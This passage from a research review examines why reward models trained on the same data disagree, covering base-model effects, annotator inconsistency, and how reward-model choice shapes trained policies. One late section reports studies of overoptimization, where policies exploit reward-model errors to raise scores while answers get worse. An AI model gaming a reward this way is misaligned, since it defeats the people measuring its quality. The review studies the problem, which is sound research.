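where p is the token's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. For a token with probabilities of 10% and 30%, the score is about 0.22. For the unlikely token, it is practically zero.

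On the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" had the highest score of all tokens in the two models' shared vocabulary, and "Love" had the lowest except for a formatting mark. The researchers then paired each of three Gemma 2 models with each of seven Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and repeated the comparison on the same prompt. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairs, and the gap generally grew with model size.

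### Training on the same preferences

The strongest evidence in the 2026 paper comes from new reward models that differ only in their base model. Christian and colleagues trained them from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical settings and preference pairs. They used two public datasets, taking about 77,000 pairs from Skywork or between 13,000 and 106,000 from Unified Feedback. They saved the Skywork models every 1,000 training steps and used each saved version to score the whole vocabulary.

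The gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start of training. Gemma's scores for some agency words then rose, as did Llama's for some communion words, but the two rankings stopped converging about a third of the way through, and the gap never closed. By step 4,000 of 9,578, two random tokens were already in their final order about 87% of the time for Llama and 92% for Gemma. More passes through the same data probably would not have narrowed the gap much.

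More preference pairs did help. The table summarises the runs, together with a pair of released models that the team included for comparison.

| Base models | Preference pairs | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 (Skywork) | Narrower than at the start, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 106,000 (Unified Feedback) | Smaller with more data; mitigating it took about 100,000 pairs |
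| Qwen and either of the others | Up to 106,000 | Did not close |
| Llama and Gemma, released models | Over 630,000 | Still large |

About 100,000 pairs is a realistic amount, since the Skywork dataset has about 77,000 and the full Unified Feedback dataset about 850,000. But the Qwen result shows that this amount may not be enough for other base models. The Qwen-based reward model favoured communion words more strongly than Gemma's, and its gap seemed to widen during training on the Skywork data. The released models in the last row are harder to interpret because their developer used a method that deliberately preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its leanings.

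These runs show that the base model can make rankings differ even when the data and settings are the same. They do not show how much this difference would vary between seeds, because every run used the same seed. They also measure only how the models rank words, not whether the models are equally accurate, which the definition of an arbitrary judgment requires.

### Equal averages with different strengths

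To test their benchmark, RewardBench 2, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models with various base models, preference data and settings. In most categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The table shows their best accuracy results for two base models, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. "Focus" tests whether a reward model recognises an answer that stays on the subject. The average also covers three categories not shown.

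| Preference data | Base model | Average | Safety | Mathematics | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | Qwen | 63.7 | 78.4 | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| Tulu | Llama | 69.4 | 86.7 | 63.9 | 76.2 |
| Skywork | Qwen | 64.5 | 83.6 | 71.6 | 83.4 |
| Skywork | Llama | 70.5 | 92.0 | 66.7 | 92.3 |
| Both | Qwen | 73.3 | 79.8 | 71.6 | 81.4 |
| Both | Llama | 72.8 | 89.6 | 61.7 | 90.7 |

The two reward models had nearly the same average across both datasets combined, so a developer looking only at that number would have had no reason to prefer either. But the Llama-based model was about ten points better on safety and about ten points worse on mathematics. These gaps mean the models disagreed on at least 9% of the prompts in each of the three categories shown, and probably on many more.

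Some of these differences could be due to chance. In the *ActiveUltraFeedback* experiment, safety scores on the same benchmark had a standard deviation of 3.6 points when only the seed changed, so two retrained models would typically differ by several points. But the Llama-based model led on safety by at least eight points with all three datasets, which would rarely happen by chance. The evidence for mathematics is weaker, because Qwen's lead ranged from 0.6 to 9.9 points and the test has only 183 prompts. The figures also come from the best run for each combination, so the settings may not have been identical.

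A reward model's score depends on the base model's later training as well as its pretraining. Malik and colleagues used the same combined data to build reward models from several versions of one pretrained Llama model. Average scores ranged from 64.9 for the reward model built on the pretrained version to 72.8 for the one built on Meta's instruction-following version. Describing a reward model only as "built on Llama" therefore omits which version the developer chose.

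### Favouring answers from the same family

Malik and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer text from their own base model. They collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Tulu, Llama and Qwen rank the answers. (Tulu is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI trained from Llama.) A high rank alone doesn't show such a preference, because some of the eight language models may write better answers. The researchers therefore compared how different groups of reward models ranked the same answers.

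Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own family somewhat higher than the other groups did. The researchers call this preference slight, but it was statistically significant and remained when they separated the reward models by preference data. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on the Tulu preferences favoured Tulu's answers more.

This finding addresses one weakness of the single-token studies by showing that the base model affects how a reward model ranks full answers to ordinary prompts. The effect may not involve values such as freedom or love, because the reward models could be scoring answers higher for a model family's typical phrasing or layout.

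### Disagreement between released models on ordinary answers

Few studies report how often two released reward models disagree about full answers. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did so in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* while checking a method of adjusting rewards. The paper treats alignment as a Stackelberg game, in which one player first commits to a reward function and the language model then responds to it. To test whether the method's gains carried over from one reward model to another, the researchers needed to know how much reward models disagree.

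They had a Qwen3 model write ten answers to each of 300 prompts from HH-RLHF. Three released reward models ranked the answers, and the paper reports results for two of the three possible pairs of reward models. The table shows these results beside the helpfulness results that Eisenstein and colleagues obtained with their largest reward models.

| Reward models compared | Pairs of answers ranked in opposite orders | Prompts with the same top answer |
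|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | 14.0% | 54.7% (16 answers) |
| Different pretraining seeds | 18.8% | 43.6% (16 answers) |
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork's Llama-based model | 31.0% | 35.7% (10 answers) |
| UltraRM-13B and Skywork's Qwen-based model | 40.3% | 19.7% (10 answers) |

The second pairing is close to what two random rankings would produce, which is disagreement on 50% of pairs and the same top answer out of ten for 10% of prompts. Two reward models that were each 72% accurate and made independent errors would also disagree about 40% of the time. Switching from either Skywork model to UltraRM would usually change the answer a best-of-10 system returns.

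These figures cannot be attributed to the base model alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the models' different preference data and annotators, and their comparison cannot separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the base model. The models may also differ in accuracy. On RewardBench 2, the Qwen-based Skywork model scored 78.4, while the Llama-based one scored 73.1. If one model predicts people's preferences better than another, their disagreement is partly due to that difference in accuracy. The rates therefore show how much can change when a developer replaces one released reward model with another, but they don't show how much of that change is arbitrary.

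### Whether the choice of base model is arbitrary

Besides considering price, licence and accuracy, developers may choose a base model to match the policy. Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked less well when the reward model came from a different model family than the policy. Developers may therefore have a technical reason to prefer one base model over another, which they don't have when choosing a random seed.

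A reason for choosing a base model does not justify every effect of that choice. Suppose a developer picks Qwen because it is good at mathematics. If the resulting reward model recognises correct solutions more often, the developer's reason justifies those judgments. If it also ranks communion words above agency words, the choice of Qwen is arbitrary with respect to that ranking, because the developer's reason does not support it.

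One objection is that the effect is too regular to count as arbitrary. Christian and colleagues distinguish it from the effect of a random seed, because it appears across versions and sizes of the same model family. On this view, a Llama-based reward model that favours "freedom" is biased rather than arbitrary, and retraining it with new seeds would probably not change the preference. That is correct as long as the base model stays fixed. But if the developer could just as well have used Gemma, the preference still depends on a choice that nobody made in order to get that preference. Whether a judgment is arbitrary therefore depends on which alternatives the developer could reasonably have chosen.

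A developer would have better grounds for accepting Llama-based reward models' scores for words like "freedom" if those models predicted people's preferences more accurately and the scores were part of the reason. None of these studies shows this. The EloEverything rankings do not establish whether people's values are closer to Llama's or Gemma's, and the RewardBench 2 results show that reward models built on two different base models can have almost the same average accuracy but very different strengths.

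The regularity of the effect may make it more serious. Differences caused by random seeds should partly cancel out across companies that train their own reward models, but a preference inherited from a popular base model would not, because every company that used the model could inherit it. Christian and colleagues concentrated on Llama and Gemma because both were so common among the leading models on RewardBench.

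The evidence for a difference in values still comes mainly from one-word answers. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, but its searches for two- and three-token answers used a single Gemma-based model, so they could not compare base models. A more practical test would be to train reward models on several base models with the same preference pairs, keep those with similar accuracy, and compare their preferences between full answers to questions like the one about the brother's loan. If a developer then chose a model because of those preferences, they would be deliberately choosing between values.

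## Evidence from the human labels

Reward models learn from annotators' choices, so some of the models' disagreement may come from those choices. When annotators disagree, retrained models can prefer different responses, but they can also all learn the same mistakes. Annotator disagreement about a pair is therefore not enough to predict whether reward models will disagree about it.

### Labels that contradict a consensus of principles

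Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much freedom annotators have in deciding which answer is better. They call this alignment discretion, by analogy with judicial discretion. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that sought public input on how AI should behave. For each preference pair and each principle, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge which answer followed the principle better, or whether neither did. They then used the results to sort the pairs into three groups.

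| Group | Condition |
|---|---|
| Consensus | At least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other |
| Conflict | Some principles favour one answer and some favour the other |
| Indifference | No principle favours either answer |

In one conflict from HH-RLHF, a user asks how to convince a friend of atheism. One answer asks whether it would help to understand how belief can be good for the friend. The other asks how the user wants to persuade the friend. GPT-4o judged the first answer more balanced and better at avoiding harm, and the second more helpful and obedient. The annotator chose the first.

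Conflicts made up 15–20% of pairs. In conflicts and cases of indifference, annotators have to use their own judgment. When the principles reach a consensus, Buyl and colleagues call a choice against it arbitrary. Their measure, discretion arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs on which an annotator chose against the consensus, excluding pairs where the annotator had no preference. They applied it to people, reward models and language models, using the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and another public safety dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF.

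| Who or what chose | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 28.9% | 14.4% |
| Reward model built on Llama-3 8B | 21.8% | 13.6% |
| Reward model built on Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 13.1% |
| Most downloaded reward model for each dataset | 21.0% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Discretion arbitrariness is different from the arbitrariness of a preference that flips between equally accurate models. A reward model that contradicts the principles on 22% of consensus pairs may do so on the same pairs after every retraining. None of its judgments on consensus pairs would then depend on the random seed. Conversely, discretion arbitrariness does not count flips on pairs where the principles conflict or are indifferent.

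If two reward models prefer different answers on a consensus pair, exactly one of them contradicts the consensus. The Llama-based and Mistral-based models had almost the same accuracy on HH-RLHF, 75.3% and 75.0%. They contradicted the consensus on 21.8% and 22.9% of the consensus pairs, so they could disagree with each other on anywhere from 1% to 45% of those pairs.

People and reward models contradict the consensus at similar rates, but they may do so partly on different pairs. If the Llama-based model matches the annotators on consensus pairs as often as it does on the whole test set, it differs from them on 24.7% of those pairs. The formula for overlapping errors then implies that both contradict the consensus on (28.9 + 21.8 − 24.7) / 2 = 13% of pairs. That is twice what independent choices would produce, but less than half of the annotators' 28.9%. On this estimate, the reward model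 learned some of the annotators' departures from the principles but not others, and added some of its own.

To study conflicts between principles, Buyl and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that gives more weight to the principles annotators sided with more often. Annotators on HH-RLHF gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and little to helpfulness or free speech. The Llama-based reward model ordered 14.3% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators, and the Mistral-based one 20.5%. The standard errors are about 5 and 6 percentage points, so the difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

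### How much depends on GPT-4o

The figures for human annotators depend on the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgments. As Buyl and colleagues point out, GPT-4o almost never contradicted the consensus because the consensus came from its own judgments. Claude and DeepSeek contradicted it far more often. Buyl and colleagues tested GPT-4o for position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, and found that it affected only 0.7% of cases on HH-RLHF. That test doesn't measure whether GPT-4o correctly judges which answer is crueller.

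A rough calculation shows how much such mistakes could matter. Suppose GPT-4o's consensus favours the wrong answer on 9.3% of pairs, the rate at which Claude contradicted it, and that these mistakes are unrelated to the annotators' choices. If t is the annotators' true rate of contradiction, then

0.907t + 0.093(1 − t) = 0.289

which gives t = 24%. With DeepSeek's 15.6% instead, t falls to 19%. If all of GPT-4o's mistakes fell on pairs where annotators had contradicted it, the true rate would be as low as 13%.

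Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on whether another judge would give the same labels in *SEAL*, a study of HH-RLHF. They used GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, to label each answer for features such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In the 2024 preprint, they repeated the labelling on a random 1% of the data with two small open models, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B. The models largely agreed about harmlessness and somewhat less about helpfulness, but their labels for sentiment and eloquence could be entirely uncorrelated. Changing the judge may therefore have little effect on judgments about avoiding harm, but more on judgments about vaguer principles such as "prioritize common good". The smaller models may also have been worse at the task.

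Even with a perfect judge, a "consensus" is weaker than it sounds, because one principle is enough to create it if the other 20 don't apply. For example, an annotator who picks a clear answer over a vague one might contradict a consensus based only on "avoid professional advice". HH-RLHF also has only one human label per pair, so the data can't show whether a contradiction was a mistake, a considered judgment or a minority view.

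### Ambiguous pairs

Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only one model's training data included HH-RLHF. That model is also the "most downloaded" one that Buyl and colleagues tested on HH-RLHF. In 26% of the dataset's 160,800 pairs, it preferred the answer that annotators had rejected, even though it had trained on that dataset.

The table divides the pairs by whether each reward model matched the human label. The last column gives the share on which GPT-4 Turbo's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness also favoured the annotator's choice. This share must exclude pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo was indifferent, because they made up 73% of the dataset.

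| Without HH-RLHF | With HH-RLHF | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo sided with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | Matched | 48% | 86% |
| Did not match | Matched | 26% | 74% |
| Matched | Did not match | 8% | 47% |
| Did not match | Did not match | 18% | 34% |

On the pairs where neither reward model matched the human label, GPT-4 Turbo sided with the reward models about two-thirds of the time. Many of these labels may be mistakes that the models overrode after training on thousands of other comparisons. This could also explain why all three reward models contradicted GPT-4o's consensus on HH-RLHF less often than the annotators did. But language models may also share a view of helpfulness and harmlessness that differs from people's, as Revel and colleagues suggest.

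Reward models were also more likely to contradict a label when the two answers were similar, and many pairs were indistinguishable on manual inspection. The 73% figure probably overstates the problem because GPT-4 Turbo gave only yes-or-no labels, so two answers that were both helpful and harmless counted as tied even if one was much better.

In a further test, a language model reworded a random 1% of the pairs while trying to keep the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human labels on these pairs fell from 74% to 71%. Some of its preferences were evidently weak enough that rewording reversed them. Other training runs might reverse them too, but the study couldn't test this because it examined only one finished model.

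### Annotators who contradict themselves

Even one person's labels can be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that some labels do not record a preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people often answer questions they have no opinion on, and that their answers can change when they are asked again. People form some preferences only when asked, and those preferences depend on how the question is worded.

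Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of the same answer to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and that 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They counted only inconsistent cases, so these figures do not show how common the problem is.

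Ghafouri and colleagues report that, in a different dataset, filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. The data come from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted people above the median on this ratio as inconsistent.

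They then simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of consistent annotators reached the opposite majority judgment on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The reported 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. If so, removing the inconsistent half would have changed 17 judgments, or 11.3%. Keeping a random half of the annotators would also change a few judgments, so the effect of inconsistency itself may be even smaller.

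A more basic weakness is that the measure of inconsistency compares a person's ratings of different prompts, which Li and colleagues chose to range from benign to harmful. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm near 100 counts as consistent, while one who distinguishes a researcher's question from a dangerous request may count as inconsistent. This could help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Nearly two-thirds of the prompts were also meant to fall in the middle of the scale, where majorities are easiest to reverse.

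A better test compares requests that mean the same thing. Three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms differed only in wording, and the same annotator rated the two versions more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One annotator gave 93 and 12 to two versions of a question about how security researchers reverse-engineer an app. This is stronger evidence that labels can depend on wording, but it comes from only three pairs and from ratings of prompts, while reward models usually learn from comparisons of answers. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators would improve a reward model.

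### Why annotators disagree with each other

In many disagreements between annotators, no one has made a mistake. *Diverging Preferences* examined individual labels in the datasets MultiPref (four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (three to five). After excluding pairs on which everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, it found opposing preferences on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

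The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded likely causes, often more than one per pair.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |

Refusals caused further disagreements, mainly in MultiPref. Annotators disagreed about whether the model should refuse, or about which of two refusals was better.

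Length matters as a cause of disagreement between people because reward models tend to favour long answers. The models may therefore all favour the longer answer even when people disagree about length. In one MultiPref pair, the question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer has 356 words and the other 53, and a reader could reasonably want either.

Standard reward models were poor at recognising divided opinion. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained to predict average ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed, and 0.86 points apart when most of them saw a tie. When annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, the gap was 1.34 points, closer to the gap for agreement than to the gap for a tie. Training on every annotator's label instead of the majority's made the models less decisive overall, but they still treated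 divided and agreed pairs alike.

When most MultiPref annotators saw a tie, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a released reward model, still gave its preferred answer a 76% chance of winning on average, compared with 84% when annotators agreed. By the Bradley–Terry formula, 76% corresponds to a lead of about 1.2 points. If the lead varied across retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, as in the earlier example, it would reverse only about 1% of the time. Divided labels can thus produce a stable preference, but whether they do so in practice depends on how much the lead varies between training runs, which can't be determined from one model's scores.

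### How to tell three cases apart

A developer needs both repeated labels and repeated training to tell a contested preference from an arbitrary one. They could have many people compare the same answers, then retrain the reward model with different seeds and keep the versions that are about equally accurate. The table uses invented counts for 20 annotators and 30 reward models.

| Prompt and answers | Annotators for answer 1 | Models for answer 1 | Result |
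|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a church organ: clear or muddled instructions | 19 of 20 | 17 of 30 | People agree, models flip |
| Lending a brother money: a recommendation or a list | 11 of 20 | 16 of 30 | People divide, models flip |
| Gold or silver necklace: a long or short answer | 11 of 20 | 30 of 30 | People divide, models are unanimous |

People know which answer about the church organ they prefer, so the labels do not cause the flips. The training data probably contain too little about organ repair for the reward model to learn that preference. More comparisons of similar answers should help. Gomez and colleagues found similar cases among their toxicity classifiers.

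People disagree about the brother's loan, and the random seed determines which answer a reward model scores higher. More careful training might make the models agree, but there would still be no answer that people in general prefer. The developer has to decide how to handle the disagreement among people, and one option is to fit an ensemble to the range of opinion.

The necklace example is the easiest to miss, because every reward model favours the long answer and a test with new seeds finds nothing wrong. (If people and models all agree on an answer, there is no conflict to explain. If the models unanimously favour the answer that people reject, they share a stable error.)

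Small samples can put a pair in the wrong row. If 70% of people prefer an answer, four randomly chosen annotators will all choose the same answer 25% of the time. Even with 20 annotators, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The example uses 30 models because small samples of models are unreliable too.

Asking the same people again adds another distinction. An even split could mean two camps with firm opinions or a group of people who would each answer differently next week. Let pᵢ be the probability that person i chooses answer 1 on a given occasion. Then

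conflict between two people − conflict between two answers from one person = 2 × variance of pᵢ

If annotators split into two equal camps with settled views, two annotators picked at random disagree 50% of the time and nobody contradicts themselves, so the difference between the disagreement and self-contradiction rates is 50 percentage points. If everyone is tossing a coin, both rates are 50% and the difference is zero. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 project.

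### When models agree and people do not

Suppose 55% of people prefer the longer answer in every pair. If many annotators label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, nearly all the labels will favour the longer answer. These labels don't record that 45% of people disagreed, so training can push the reward model's predicted probability that a person prefers the longer answer far above 55%.

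Keeping every label avoids this false confidence, but retrained models can still all favour the same answer. A well-calibrated reward model would learn a lead of only 0.2 points for the longer answer. In the earlier example, about a third of retrainings reversed a lead of that size, because it varied between retrainings with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. With enough data to reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 points, almost no retrainings would favour the shorter answer. Best-of-n would then return the longer answer whichever reward model the developer used, although nearly half of users would prefer the shorter one.

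More data can therefore make models unanimous on a pair they used to disagree about, even though people disagree about it as much as before. Ambiguity and discrepancy would fall to zero and self-consistency would rise to 1. These values would be correct, because the seed no longer affects the result, but they would not reveal that the developer had settled a contested question by choosing whom to ask and how to combine their answers.

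The choice of annotators may matter as much as the seed. Another group might favour the shorter answer by 55% to 45%, and every reward model trained on its labels could then learn the same preference. In PluriHarms, people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher harm ratings, while more educated people gave lower ones. Such traits explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, or 7% when their interactions were included, so recruiting by demographic group would not capture most of the differences between people.

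*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al.) proposes a reward model that learns a distribution of rewards for each answer from all the annotators' labels. It was better than standard models at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on, scoring 0.16 higher on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Developers can use it to detect disagreement between people, but it does not show whether retrained models would disagree.

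MultiPref includes each annotator's label, so a researcher could directly test how much the choice of labels adds to disagreement between reward models. The researcher would train one set of models, drawing one of the four annotators' labels at random for each pair and redrawing the labels for each model. A second set would use one fixed draw and change only the seed. If models in the first set disagreed on 18% of new pairs and those in the second on 14%, the choice of labels would account for the extra 4 percentage points. Comparing the same models on pairs where annotators agreed and pairs where they were divided would show how much of the remaining 14% occurs where people also disagree.

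## Whether the disagreement reaches the trained language model

Users see only the policy's answers, so a flipped preference affects them only if it changes what the policy writes. In best-of-n sampling, the reward model directly picks which answer users see. In Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-16 test, using a different fine-tuning seed changed over 40% of the largest reward models' top picks. Reinforcement learning is less direct, because the scores act through thousands of small updates to the policy's weights.

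### How far one flipped preference can move a policy

With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy changes the odds between two answers as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

In the brother's loan example, reward model A scores the recommendation to refuse 0.7 points higher than the list, and reward model B scores it 0.9 points lower. The table shows how often the best policy would recommend refusing if it could give only these two answers.

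| Penalty strength β | Starts at 50%, trained with A | Starts at 50%, trained with B | Starts at 99%, trained with A | Starts at 99%, trained with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | over 99% | under 1% | over 99% | 1% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | over 99% | 98% |
| 5 | 53% | 46% | 99% | 99% |

When the penalty for moving away from the starting policy is weak, two reward models that prefer opposite answers produce policies that favor opposite answers. A strong penalty keeps the two policies almost the same. The disagreement also matters less if the starting policy hardly ever writes one of the two answers.

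Real training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, and it adjusts weights that all prompts share. Disagreements that go in random directions on different prompts should therefore partly cancel. A consistent bias, such as the higher scores that Llama-based reward models gave to words like "freedom", would add up across prompts. Experiments are needed to measure how much of the disagreement reaches the trained model.

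### A reward model in place of people

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the policy trained on it. They used another reward model in place of people's true preferences, because nobody can look those up for every answer a policy might write.

They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using about 112,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets and randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model in turn played the true preference while the other nine served as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. The team optimised a policy for each reward model in two ways, by best-of-1,280 and by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, without a penalty for drift. They then calculated

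share of gain kept = (proxy-trained policy − starting policy) / (truth-trained policy − starting policy)

where each term is the policy's average score from the reward model playing the true preference. If the starting policy scores 1, the policy trained on the true preference 3 and the policy trained on the proxy 2.5, the proxy kept 75% of the possible gain.

The correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the share of gain kept was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.64 with PPO. Squared, these correlations mean that accuracy accounted for about 57% of the variation in the share kept with best-of-n and 41% with PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality, although the paper shows this spread only in plots and does not quantify it. The most accurate proxy did not always produce the best policy. Under PPO, its policy had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.52 among the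 proxies' policies, about the score it would get if it always ranked second.

Accuracy in this design is the rate at which two reward models agree, so the experiment also tests how well disagreement on preference pairs predicts differences between policies. Swapping the proxy and the true preference leaves the accuracy the same, but it changed the share of gain kept. That share also took more extreme values under PPO than under best-of-n. The disagreement rate between two reward models therefore does not determine how much a policy loses by training on the wrong one.

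The ten reward models were trained with different amounts of label noise, so some are plainly worse than others. Developers who choose among equally accurate models face a narrower range of accuracy. In a side experiment closer to that case, Wen and colleagues trained reward models on the first tenth of the data, the first two tenths and so on. They found that accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, and suggest that the models' accuracies may have been too similar.

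Some ranking errors also do more damage than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) trained language models with 13 reward models, three times with each, and found that accuracy measures that account for how harmful each error is predicted the language models' gains better than plain accuracy did. This is another reason to weight flipped preferences rather than count them equally.

### Equal accuracy, different speed

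Two reward models can rank every answer the same way and still train different policies. In this invented example, the policy answers the loan question with a recommendation half the time, with a list half the time, and almost never with an insult.

| Answer | Share of the policy's answers | Score from model C | Score from model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| List | 50% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
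| Insult | almost 0% | 0 | 0 |

Models C and D agree on all three pairs, so they have the same accuracy whatever the labels are. The further an answer's score exceeds the policy's average, the more reinforcement learning raises that answer's probability. The average is 0.95 with model C and 0.55 with model D, so the recommendation exceeds it by 0.05 points with C and 0.45 points with D. Training with D therefore moves the policy nine times as fast. The margin is smaller with C because most of its score range separates the two sensible answers from an insult that the policy never writes.

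In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the answers that the policy is likely to give. In this example, it is 0.0025 with C and 0.2025 with D. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of this variance, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time tenfold. For simplified policies with a separate weight for each answer, they prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model and fast with a very inaccurate one.

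In their main experiment, the team again used another reward model to stand in for the true preference. They trained five reward models for a policy built on Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and varied how many of the training pairs came from that policy's own answers. Three of the five had nearly the same accuracy on pairs from UltraFeedback.

| Training pairs from the policy | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
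|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.56 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.44 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.31 |

A developer who saw only the UltraFeedback figures would have no reason to prefer one of these models, and might even pick the last. According to Razin and colleagues, reward models that are accurate on such a dataset but much less accurate on the policy's own answers work poorly for training the policy. They tend to give high scores to answers that are no better.

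After one pass through the prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the policy's gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but the comparison covers only a handful of reward models, including one the team deliberately made perfectly accurate but slow to improve the policy. When the researchers trained several language models with four released reward models, the reward model that produced the highest true reward depended on the language model.

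Speed matters because developers usually stop after a few passes through the data. Two equally accurate reward models could therefore produce different policies even if they agree on every preference. Ambiguity, discrepancy and self-consistency would not capture this difference, and it does not affect best-of-n. The three reward models in the table were deliberately trained on different data, so the experiment does not show how much reward variance changes with the random seed.

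### When the policy learns to exploit errors

Further training can raise a reward model's scores while the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured it for 14 released reward models on mathematics problems, where a correct solution can serve as the true preference. They drew up to 1,024 answers to each problem and plotted two curves as best-of-n chose from more and more answers, one for the reward model's own score and one for the true reward. Their measure is

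γ = area between the two curves / area under the true-reward curve

A γ near 0 means that the true reward rose as the reward model's scores implied. Differences in γ explained more than 70% of the variation in results after PPO. The match with best-of-64 results was also strong but less informative, because γ itself comes from best-of-n on many of the same problems.

Ordinary benchmark accuracy explained at most 3% of the variation in γ when the test compared one human-written solution with one answer from an unaligned model. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell them apart by length alone, whether or not the mathematics was right. Accuracy explained as much as 94% of the variation when the test compared three correct answers with three incorrect ones, drawn from a range of language models. Part of the gap between accuracy and policy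 quality therefore comes from weak tests. Kim and colleagues warn against designing benchmarks only to match γ, because the designs that matched it best did not predict PPO results best.

Other results suggest that the choice of reward model sometimes matters little. Malik and colleagues found that PPO produced about equally good policies with reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, except when the reward model's starting point differed from the policy's. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), switching between reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters changed results on code by less than 1%, although the largest gave about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on a mathematics competition. By contrast, *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the larger of two reward models with similar preference accuracy produced clearly better policies.

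All of these tests measure ability. Two policies can solve the same number of coding problems and still give opposite advice about the brother's loan.

### Retraining the language model itself

A policy can also change when the reward stays the same. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three language models on survey questions to which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers. They varied the mix of Democratic and Republican answers in the training data. Then, among the model's answers that matched either party's majority, they measured the share that matched the Democratic one. They repeated the training with three seeds, which changed the order of the data, the starting values of the added LoRA weights and the answers sampled during reinforcement learning.

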